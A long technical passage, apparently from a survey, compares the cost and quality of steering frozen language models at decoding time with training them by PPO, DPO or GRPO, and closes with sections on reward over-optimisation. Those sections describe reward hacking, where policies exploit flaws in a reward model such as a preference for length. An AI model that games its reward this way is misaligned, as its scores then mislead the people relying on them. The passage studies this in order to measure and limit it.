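The break-even volume grows in proportion to the number of rollouts. The PPO run by Li and colleagues had 307,200 rollouts and took 388 GPU-hours, or 1.4 million GPU-seconds. Generation took about 1.4 GPU-seconds per answer. If a guide as large as the policy, with one pass per token, doubled the generation time, break-even would come after about 990,000 answers, or 3.4 million counting the earlier PPO steps that the run depended on. This case is hypothetical because the study did not test guided decoding.

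For a guide of this kind, the break-even volume equals the number of rollouts times the ratio of total training time to generation time. The ratio is 3.2 in Li and colleagues' run. In the GRPO runs that Zhang and colleagues timed, generation took 91% to 98% of the total, so the ratio is just above 1. A developer with such a run would break even after serving roughly as many answers as the policy generated during training, assuming the service generates answers about as efficiently as the training run did.

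$T$ should also include failed runs. If a developer needs five PPO runs of similar length to find settings that work, the break-even volume is five times as high. Decoding methods also have settings to tune, but testing a new reward weight only requires generating a few answers.

### Learning through the prompt

A frozen model can also learn from scored answers without a guide. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) copies the structure of GRPO but stores the result as text. The model writes five answers to each mathematics problem, and the system scores them against the known solution. If some are right and others wrong, the same model summarises each attempt and writes a short lesson about what made the difference. It then adds the lesson to a library, uses it to revise an existing lesson, or deletes one that seems poor. The system includes the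 library in the prompt for every later request.

Three passes over 100 problems with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a 671-billion-parameter model, took under six hours and cost about $18 in fees. ReTool, by contrast, uses PPO to teach a 32-billion-parameter model to solve problems by running code. Replicating its training took Cai and colleagues about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at $0.50 per GPU-hour.

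The two methods started from very different models. The table gives accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, before and after learning. All the models could run code.

| Method and base model | Cost of learning | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, Qwen2.5-32B | about $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |
| Training-Free GRPO, Qwen3-32B | about $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
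| Training-Free GRPO, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | about $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |

Before it learned anything, DeepSeek's model was already well ahead of ReTool. The 32-billion-parameter models make a better comparison, although they come from different generations of Qwen. The text library produced about an eighth of ReTool's gain in 2024 and under a quarter in 2025. It cost far less, but $4 isn't enough to get ReTool's accuracy from a model of that size.

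Each request costs more with the frozen DeepSeek model than with ReTool's model. Cai and colleagues estimate $0.02 per problem, for 60,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output. ReTool's model costs $0.005 per problem if it solves 400 problems an hour on four rented GPUs. At a difference of $0.015 per problem, the extra cost uses up the $9,982 saved on training after about 665,000 problems. Most of that difference may come from DeepSeek's larger model rather than the added text, so this is a comparison of two complete systems, not of two ways of learning.

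It also assumes that the rented GPUs are always busy. They cost $48 a day whether or not anyone uses them, which would pay for 2,400 problems a day with the frozen model. Below that volume, the frozen model is cheaper to run even if training is free. At full load, 9,600 problems a day, the trained model would break even in 69 days. If the rental price were $2 per GPU-hour, ReTool's model would cost $0.02 per problem, the same as the frozen model, and training would never pay for itself.

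Training a small model can cost less overall than paying for an expensive frozen model on every task. *ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model to do machine learning experiments, and reports that it performed comparably to agents built on GPT-5 while using much less computation. One experiment can take hours, which would have made PPO's rollouts very slow, so the researchers trained the model on single steps from recorded experiments instead of having it complete each experiment.

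### Total time for image generation

Xie and colleagues apply the break-even idea to image generators by adding the training time to the time needed to generate all the images. Training the network for their method, HyperAlign, took 8 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 12 for FLUX, a slower generator. For 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion, they report a total time of 8.83 hours for HyperAlign, 66 for FreeDoM, and 83 for DyMO. FreeDoM and DyMO need no training but steer each image with reward gradients.

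The totals for FreeDoM and DyMO seem to be wrong. Xie and colleagues list times of 120 and 162 seconds per image with Stable Diffusion, which would make 33 and 45 hours for 1,000 images. The published totals match the times for FLUX, 240 and 300 seconds. HyperAlign's total is based on 3 seconds per image, the time for its fastest version. The version that adjusts the generator at every step takes 5 seconds, for a total of 9.4 hours. After these corrections, FreeDoM and DyMO still take four or five times as long as HyperAlign, instead of seven to nine times.

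With the slower version of HyperAlign and the listed times, the break-even volumes are:

| Generator | Method without training | Seconds per image | HyperAlign's seconds per image | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | FreeDoM | 120 | 5 | 250 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DyMO | 162 | 5 | 183 |
| FLUX | FreeDoM | 240 | 20 | 196 |
| FLUX | DyMO | 300 | 20 | 154 |
| FLUX | Best-of-20 | 300 | 20 | 154 |

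These volumes are low because steering each image is slow and the HyperAlign network takes little compute to train. Xie and colleagues also cite 216 GPU-hours for DanceGRPO, which adapts GRPO to image generators. If that figure applies to Stable Diffusion, DanceGRPO would need about 6,600 images to break even with FreeDoM. The choice of training method alone changes the break-even volume by a factor of more than 25.

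### Few answers, changing rewards and mass deployment

Researchers who need few answers are usually better off leaving the weights frozen. If a group wanted to compare five existing reward models on 200 summaries each, five PPO runs like the one by Rashid and colleagues would take 530 A100-minutes. ARGS would add 300 minutes of decoding with the slow software, or about 38 with batched scoring. DPO wouldn't help directly, because it learns from comparisons and the group wants to test reward models.

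Decoding also costs less overall for much larger services if they would have to retrain often, because the cost of each training run is spread over only the answers given before the next run. The same is true of a service with a separate reward for each user. A user who asks for 50 answers a day would take 70 days to reach a break-even volume of 3,500, and their preferences might change before then. Adapters that take little compute to train could lower the break-even volume, but the service would have to train and store a set for every user.

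With mass deployment, training costs much less than guided decoding. A service that generates a million answers a day would pass the break-even point in the larger PPO example, 3.4 million answers, in four days. Even if the reward changed every month, each trained version would serve about 30 million answers, so the training run would have to be roughly nine times as expensive before guided decoding with an equal-sized guide cost less.

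A developer who can't predict demand can start with guided decoding and train once the extra spending on decoding equals the cost of training. If demand stops before that point, decoding was the cheaper choice. If it continues, the developer will have spent twice the cost of training, which is the worst case under this rule. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after the choice between renting and buying skis.

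Spending on decoding first can also make later training cheaper. A service that uses best-of-8 generates and scores eight answers for every request, and Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN method trains on this kind of data. If users let the service train on their prompts, it can switch to a trained model without generating a new set of answers.

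## Whether a frozen model can match a trained one

All of these cost comparisons depend on a frozen model answering about as well as a trained one. PPO and DPO usually train a model towards answers that people prefer, and a decoding method can use a reward model for the same purpose. GRPO often trains a model to solve mathematics problems correctly. Power sampling, a decoding method from 2025, is meant to match that kind of training without a reward model or an answer checker. Because these goals differ, a good result on either preferences or reasoning is little evidence of a good result on the other.

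### ARGS against PPO and DPO

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with both training methods on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. All three started from a fine-tuned OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

Diversity falls when an answer repeats the same short word sequences, and coherence measures how close the answer's meaning is to the prompt's.

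ARGS's reward lead of 0.10 over PPO is tiny. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers' scores differed by 0.10, people would pick the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. Khanov and colleagues give no standard errors and describe the two rewards as comparable.

The comparison uses the same 350-million-parameter reward model to guide ARGS, train PPO and score the answers. This favours ARGS, which uses the reward model when choosing each token of the test answers, while the PPO-trained model relies on what it learned from other prompts. PPO also gives up some reward to stay close to the reference model, and the table doesn't account for that.

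The tuning was also uneven. Khanov and colleagues chose ARGS's settings by average reward on validation data, but ran PPO for one epoch with its software's default settings. The DPO run looks poor, since a diversity of 0.096 means heavy repetition. Its learning rate was ten times what Rashid and colleagues used for DPO with adapters, even though adapters usually need a higher rate than full training. ARGS therefore performed comparably to PPO and DPO runs that more tuning might have improved.

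As a check that doesn't depend on the reward model, GPT-4 scored pairs of ARGS and PPO answers from 1 to 10. ARGS won or tied in 72.33% of comparisons, which equals 217 out of 300, the number of prompts in the study's other GPT-4 tests. PPO won the remaining 27.67%. The result doesn't separate ARGS's wins from ties, so if more than 44.7% of the comparisons were ties, PPO won more often than ARGS.

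ARGS also didn't make up for a lack of fine-tuning on demonstrations. It raised the average reward of pretrained LLaMA-7B from 3.98 to 5.03, but the fine-tuned version scored 5.73 with greedy decoding alone.

### FaRMA and the precision of small tests

Rashid and colleagues graded their answers with a reward model other than the one that guides FaRMA, which removes one problem with the ARGS comparison. They also report standard errors:

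| Average reward | Summaries (100) | Dialogue (50) | UltraFeedback (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 1.18 ± 0.12 | −1.62 ± 0.28 |
| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 1.41 ± 0.18 | −1.35 ± 0.31 |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 1.92 ± 0.19 | – |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | −1.20 ± 0.21 |
| DPO with adapters | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 1.73 ± 0.17 | −1.22 ± 0.29 |
| PPO | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 1.92 ± 0.22 | – |

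On summaries, FaRMA and PPO have the same average score. If we treat the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.21, so the 95% interval runs from −0.40 to 0.40. PPO's whole gain over the unsteered model was 1.07. The data therefore rule out a large gap, but a gap a third the size of PPO's gain could easily go undetected. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 would require about 3,300 summaries.

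The dialogue test is too small to show whether FaRMA matches PPO. FaRMA scored 0.12 points lower, with an interval for the difference from −0.68 to 0.44. At the low end, FaRMA would lose nearly all of PPO's 0.74-point gain. In the UltraFeedback test, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, neither FaRMA nor DPO was clearly better than the unsteered model. A paired analysis of the same prompts could be more precise, but it can't be done from the published averages.

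ARGS did much worse against PPO here than in the study by Khanov and colleagues. On summaries it achieved 45% of PPO's gain, and its deficit of 0.59 is almost three standard errors. This isn't a failed replication, because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that we shouldn't generalise from ARGS's narrow win on the first dataset.

A frozen model can get more reward than PPO if it searches long enough. With a high acceptance threshold, CARDS reached a reward of 2.60 ± 0.19 on summaries and 2.81 ± 0.21 on dialogue, both significantly above PPO. Its summaries took 39 times as long to generate as PPO's, and its dialogue answers 25 times as long. However, CARDS appears to have had an advantage, because the reward model that selected its segments also scored its answers. Rashid and colleagues set its default threshold equal to DPO's average reward, which makes sense only if the same reward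 model did both.

The published samples also show that a reward score can be a poor measure of quality. When a user asks what could guide us to be morally good, the CARDS answer contains a question about what "our" means, followed by a passage about an HIV protein. In a summarisation example, a woman complains that she always has to suggest plans to her boyfriend. FaRMA's summary wrongly adds that he is more likely to suggest them, while PPO's summary gets the complaint right. These are single examples, but Rashid and colleagues also described the performance of PPO and DPO as favourable, based on GPT-4's judgements over the whole test.

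### Choosing among 64 answers

The token-level comparisons with PPO used models with at most 2.8 billion parameters. In September 2026, Hosseini and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been fine-tuned on demonstrations and then frozen. Their two methods draw 64 answers and use a preference model to compare them in pairs. Best-of-Nash exactly computes the equilibrium described earlier, and Nash Mirror Descent approximates it with less computation.

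A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each chosen answer with a reference answer from the dataset. It judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a change of verdict counted as a draw. The expected win rate is the share of wins plus half the share of draws, over 100 prompts per dataset:

| | Summaries | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, one sample | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
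| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

Hosseini and colleagues compare these results with a DPO-trained version of the same model only on summaries. They write in one place that their methods match the DPO model, and in another that Best-of-Nash approaches it as the number of samples grows. They left out the other two datasets because the DPO model had trained on them, which would have made the comparison unfair. The test therefore measures how well DPO training on other tasks carries over to summaries. A developer who wanted good summaries would presumably train on summaries, and we can't tell from this experiment how well that model would do.

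They did train a model for the task in a smaller experiment, with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. The training method, Nash-MD, aims at the same kind of equilibrium as their decoding methods and used the same preference model. On HelpSteer2, the results were:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, one sample | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
| Nash-MD training | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% | 41.5% |
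| Best-of-Nash, 64 samples | 29.0% | 43.0% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| Nash Mirror Descent, 64 samples | 33.0% | 38.0% | 29.0% | 52.0% |

Training mostly turned losses into draws, while sampling more than doubled the wins. With 100 prompts, the gap between training and either decoding method is about two standard errors. Hosseini and colleagues list only one configuration for the trained model, with one training epoch, so more tuning might narrow the gap. Still, this comparison is fairer than the ARGS one, because an outside judge graded both approaches.

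Most of the benefit seems to come from having 64 answers to choose from, and the equilibrium adds little. A simpler rule, which returns the answer with the highest average score against the other 63, had a win rate of 72.5% on summaries, compared with 73.5% for Best-of-Nash. In 73.8% of the sets Hosseini and colleagues examined, the answer this rule picked beat every other one, so the equilibrium returns the same answer.

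The results fit Amini and colleagues' finding that best-of-100 scored higher than a PPO-trained model. So a frozen model can probably match PPO or DPO on human preferences when it draws dozens of complete answers and a good model selects among them. The evidence for token-level guidance is weaker. The 64-answer methods also need a lot of compute, because comparing every pair takes 2,016 calls to the preference model for each answer returned. Hosseini and colleagues got similar win rates on summaries with a preference model one-twentieth the size, which would reduce that compute considerably.

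None of these studies compares a preference-aligned frozen model with one trained using GRPO, not even the study by Hosseini and colleagues, who cite GRPO's cost as a reason to avoid training.

### Power sampling

The comparison with GRPO comes from work on reasoning. In October 2025, Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed that a frozen model could solve more problems if it favoured the answers it already considered likely. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability for a whole answer, power sampling aims to draw answers from

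$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 4$ in the main experiments. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is the optimal policy for the shared objective when the reward is $\log p(y \mid x)$ and $\beta = 1/(\alpha - 1)$, because $p \cdot \exp((\alpha-1)\log p) = p^\alpha$. The model's own log probability takes the place of a reward model.

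Sharpening would make answers to the egg question much worse. With $\alpha = 4$, the probability of "It depends" rises from 0.70 to 0.984, and the probability of the best answer falls from 0.05 to under 0.0001. Power sampling can help only where likelier answers tend to be better, which is more plausible for a calculation than for advice.

Lowering the sampling temperature differs from power sampling because it adjusts each next-token probability without accounting for what may follow. At a temperature of $1/\alpha$, the model raises each of these probabilities to the power $\alpha$ and rescales. Power sampling does the same to the probabilities of complete solutions. Suppose 40% of solutions start with "Let" and all continue in the same way, while 60% start with "Try" and split evenly among three continuations, giving each complete solution a probability of 0.20. With $\alpha = 4$, low-temperature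 sampling gives "Let" a weight of $0.4^4$ and "Try" a weight of $0.6^4$, so it picks "Let" 16% of the time. Power sampling gives them weights of $0.4^4$ and $3 \times 0.2^4$, so it picks "Let" 84% of the time, because "Let" leads to the most likely complete solution.

The sum in the formula is again far too large to compute, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution when we know only the ratios between probabilities. It works as follows:

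1. The model extends the text by a block of up to 192 tokens, sampling at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The sampler accepts the new version or keeps the old one.
4. It repeats the second and third steps ten times and then moves on to the next block, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

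The probability of accepting a new version $y'$ in place of $y$ is

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y')^\alpha\; q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\; q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current version is $y$. Because the proposals come from low-temperature sampling, most of this ratio cancels. What remains for each rewritten token is the sum of all next-token probabilities, each raised to the power $\alpha$. The sum is 1 where the model is certain of the next token and $2 \times (1/2)^4 = 1/8$ where two tokens are equally likely. Other things being equal, the sampler always accepts a rewrite with one fewer such toss-up than the old version, and accepts one with an extra toss-up one time in eight. It therefore steers towards solutions along which the model is seldom unsure.

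With enough steps, this procedure would sample from $\pi_\alpha$ exactly. Ten steps per block give only an approximation, but Karan and Du found that using more did not improve accuracy further.

### Scores against GRPO

Karan and Du compared the method with models that GRPO had trained on the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The tests were 500 other MATH problems, 164 programming problems (HumanEval), 198 science questions (GPQA), and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo compares answers to everyday requests with its own. All figures are percentages, and each method gives one final answer:

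| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
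| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct** | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of GRPO's gain with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 86% with Qwen2.5-7B, even though it gets no information about which answers are correct. GRPO's remaining lead of about 3.5 points is within the uncertainty of a 500-problem test.

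But much of the gain comes from lowering the sampling temperature, which takes no extra compute. That alone achieved 67% and 54% of GRPO's gain with the same two models, and power sampling added another 6 to 8 points.

With the Qwen models, power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval by 4 and 6 points. The standard error of such a difference is over 5 points, so the advantage may not be real. The GRPO runs also used only mathematics problems for training. A developer who cared about programming would train on programming problems too, whose tests can supply the reward.

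The largest margin, 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5, is better evidence about the GRPO run than about power sampling. GRPO left that model's accuracy on MATH500 almost unchanged and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Karan and Du had chosen settings to avoid instability, so the run illustrates that GRPO can be hard to get right, but beating it doesn't show that sampling can match successful training.

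On AlpacaEval, the only test here of general helpfulness, power sampling beat GRPO with all three models, by about one point or less. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so this doesn't show that power sampling can replace training on preferences.

### Several attempts and the cost of each

If a user can check the answers, a model needs to be right only once in several attempts. GRPO tends to do badly by this measure because its answers resemble one another. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du found that power sampling solved more MATH500 problems than GRPO for any number of attempts above one. With many attempts, GRPO's score levelled off, while power sampling's ended up matching the untrained model's. GRPO lost less variety on HumanEval, where it stayed ahead of the untrained model until about 16 attempts. Karan and Du suggest this is because many different programs can solve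 the same problem.

GRPO's answers cluster among those the untrained model gives the highest probability, while power sampling's answers are nearly as likely but more spread out. This also suggests that in these runs, GRPO mostly increased the frequency of solutions the untrained model could already produce.

For the same number of attempts, power sampling uses more computation than ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens for answers that average 679 tokens. Their approximation works well when an answer spans many blocks, but 679 tokens span only four. Adding up the rewrites block by block with their formula gives 9,600 tokens, or about 14 times the length of the answer. A GRPO-trained model could make about 14 attempts with the same amount of generation that power sampling uses for one.

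Using two rewrites per block instead of ten would cut the extra work by four-fifths. Accuracy would drop by at most 3 or 4 points and would still be 3 or 4 points higher than with no rewrites.

Karan and Du also note that the sampler generates about as many tokens per problem as one epoch of GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. But GRPO runs each epoch only once, while the sampler generates that many tokens for every answer. Suppose one epoch covers MATH's 7,500 training problems with 16 rollouts each, training takes 10 operations per parameter and token, and all answers are the same length. GRPO and the sampler would then have used equal total compute after about 46,000 answers for each epoch GRPO needs.

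### Faster samplers

Scalable Power Sampling (January 2026), one of the later attempts to make power sampling practical, brought smaller gains when applied to a model already trained with GRPO. We would expect this if GRPO had already done much of the sharpening.

Power-SMC, from February 2026, uses sequential Monte Carlo, which grows several partial answers in parallel, periodically copying the promising ones and dropping others. This suits a GPU better than a chain of rewrites because the partial answers can share a batch, while each rewrite has to wait for the decision on the previous one. An entropy-guided sampler from June 2026, which takes the model's uncertainty into account, was up to 12.6 times faster.

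Speed makes the method cheaper to use, but it can't help if the likeliest answers are wrong.

### A contrary result on harder problems

An October 2026 study of Qwen3-4B-Base found almost no benefit from power sampling on the AIME mathematics competition. Power sampling reached 13.75% accuracy on the 2025 problems, compared with 13.33% for greedy decoding. On the 2022 to 2024 problems, it did no better than standard sampling and left more answers unfinished.

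AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so 13.33% is four of them, and the difference is an eighth of a problem. A test this small could miss a gain of several points, but it would be unlikely to miss one as large as the 21 to 25 points that power sampling gained over ordinary sampling on MATH500 with the Qwen2.5 models.

The difficulty of the problems may explain much of the conflict. Suppose a model has one right and one wrong solution to a problem. If the right solution has a probability of 0.6, sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ raises that probability to 0.84, but if it has a probability of 0.4, sharpening lowers it to 0.16. Sharpening therefore helps with problems that the model usually gets right and hurts with the rest. Real problems have many solutions, so the threshold isn't exactly one half, but the same logic applies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already solved half of MATH500 in one ordinary attempt, while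 greedy decoding from Qwen3-4B-Base solved fewer than one in seven AIME problems.

The gain also depends on the baseline. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it leaves less room for improvement than ordinary sampling, which was Karan and Du's baseline. Their fairest comparison is with low-temperature sampling, which their method beat by 3 to 8 points on MATH500.

The models differ in specialisation as well as size. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is specialised for mathematics, so it may already give high probability to correct solutions that a general base model rarely generates. But Qwen2.5-7B, which isn't specialised, gained nearly as much on MATH500, so specialisation alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

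Unfinished answers suggest another cause. When a model starts repeating itself, each further repetition becomes easier to predict, so a sampler that favors high-probability text is unlikely to reject it. MATH500 answers averaged 679 tokens, well below the limit of 3,072. AIME solutions tend to be longer, so a loop or a long detour is more likely to hit the limit before the model gives an answer.

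Reinforcement learning can address both problems because it uses a checker's reward, which sharpening lacks. A confident mistake earns no reward, so training makes it less likely. An answer that runs out of tokens before giving a result usually earns none either, so the model learns to finish. ReTool's PPO training more than doubled its model's accuracy on AIME 2025. That model was much larger and could run code, but the result shows that training can produce large gains on the same competition.

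Power sampling comes close to GRPO on problems that the frozen model can often solve, but there is little evidence that it does so on harder ones. A higher token limit might leave fewer answers unfinished. However, with the original sampler, the number of generated tokens grows roughly with the square of the answer's length, and an 8,000-token solution would take more than 100 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

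## What happens when the reward model is wrong

PPO and best-of-N can both raise a reward model's score while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls. This is called *reward over-optimisation*, or reward hacking. It happens because a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and so scores some answers too highly, and a method that searches for high scores tends to find those answers.

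If a reward model's errors are purely random, choosing higher-scoring answers usually still improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and random noise, which are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average. Choosing higher-scoring answers lowers quality only if the errors are worse among those answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

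### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

Tracking true quality throughout an experiment would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and his co-authors used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the proxies with best-of-N and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and tracked how the gold score changed.

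With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. The starting model has a score of zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and its predictions remained accurate when they increased N to 60,000. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

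### How far best-of-N can move

For best-of-N, we can calculate the horizontal axis of these curves without an experiment. In the formula that Takakura and colleagues use, it multiplies an answer's probability by $Nq^{N-1}$, where $q$ is again the answer's quantile. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-N returns. The average of $\log q$ over those answers is $-1/N$, which gives the bound mentioned earlier:

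$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is exact when no answer is likely to appear twice among the samples, and an upper bound otherwise. The egg example has only three possible answers, and its divergence for best-of-4 is 0.46 nats, below the bound of 0.64.

| N | Upper bound on KL (nats) | $d$ | Largest possible increase in an answer's probability |
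|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 4 times |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 16 times |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 256 times |

The choice between best-of-16 sampling and PPO matters most when the reward model has a rare but serious flaw. If the reference model gives a badly overrated answer once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. PPO has no such limit, because if the flaw appears in one rollout and earns a high reward, training can make it more likely on every prompt, just as it can with a rare good answer.

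### Best-of-N and PPO compared

Best-of-N raises the gold score, and later lowers it, at smaller KL divergences than PPO does. But Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the two methods, because a model can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods' curves looked more alike. PPO at first needed a larger increase in the proxy score than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

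So PPO isn't worse if training stops at the right time, but it is much easier to overshoot with PPO than with best-of-N. By the fitted formulas, best-of-N loses its whole gain at four times the KL of its peak, and PPO at about 7.4 times. If the gold score peaked at N = 256, best-of-N would need more than 200 million samples per answer to lose the whole gain. In PPO without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run would lose its gain after only 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak. These figures are extrapolated from the formulas.

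A KL penalty limits how far PPO moves from the initial policy. In these experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and did not improve that score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it in methods that learn directly from comparisons, such as DPO. Win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the PPO formula, and they still declined after a correction for answer length.

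The 2022 experiment has two important gaps. It used a gold reward model, which can't reveal cases where human judges themselves prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues also left steering in the style of *GeDi* to future work, so their curves don't cover token-level guidance.

### How much optimisation the comparisons support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the design with newer models to find out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

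They prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward for a simplified model in which true rewards are normally distributed:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the limit. If $p$ is 0.01, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the highest possible gain from 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations.

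In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, although $\log M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Since best-of-N's divergence is about $\log N - 1$, the number of useful samples also grows with the data. In theory, a hundred times as many comparisons should support somewhere between 10 and 100 times as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they reweighted 8,192 sampled answers per prompt by the exponential of their proxy reward, which approximates the optimum that PPO aims for. This suggests that the comparisons limit both routes similarly. But they didn't train a policy, so the result doesn't include the effects of an actual PPO run.

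### Two answers on whether best-of-N is optimal

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail badly when we use it to pick from many samples. Suppose it overrates one answer by 10 points, enough to give it the highest score, and the reference model writes that answer once in 10,000 attempts. The mistake adds only 0.01 to the average squared error. Best-of-16 returns the answer 0.16% of the time, but best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

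Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this kind of failure. They measure success by expected true reward, and the reward model's error by its average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference model's answers. The result also depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the reference model covers the answers of some better policy $\pi^*$ that we would like to match:

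$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A smaller $C$ means better coverage. For the egg question, a policy that always gives the best answer has $C = 1/0.05 = 20$, while the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ has $C = 1.7$.

Huang et al. prove that every method that samples and scores answers has cases where its expected reward is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ below that of $\pi^*$. With $C = 20$ and a typical scoring error of $\varepsilon = 0.2$ points, this shortfall is at least 0.22 points. A better search method cannot remove it, so the developer would need a more accurate reward model or a reference model with better coverage.

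Best-of-N with a well-chosen N can reach this limit if no answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely under $\pi^*$ as under the reference model. If only the average $C$ is small, best-of-N can do worse than the limit. Making N too large also lowers the true reward. On GSM8K maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased.

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative that accepts or rejects samples to penalise large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than KL does. They prove that it reaches the limit and that, past a certain point, extra samples do no harm.

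Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N under different assumptions. They measure success by how often an answer beats one from the reference model. The reward model's error $\varepsilon$ is the share of pairs in which it picks the wrong winner, with ties counting half. Best-of-N's win rate then falls short of that of $\pi^*$ by at most an amount proportional to

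$$N \varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon) + \text{a penalty for poor coverage}$$

Increasing N raises the first term and lowers the second. With the best N, the result is within a logarithmic factor of what any method that samples and scores answers can guarantee.

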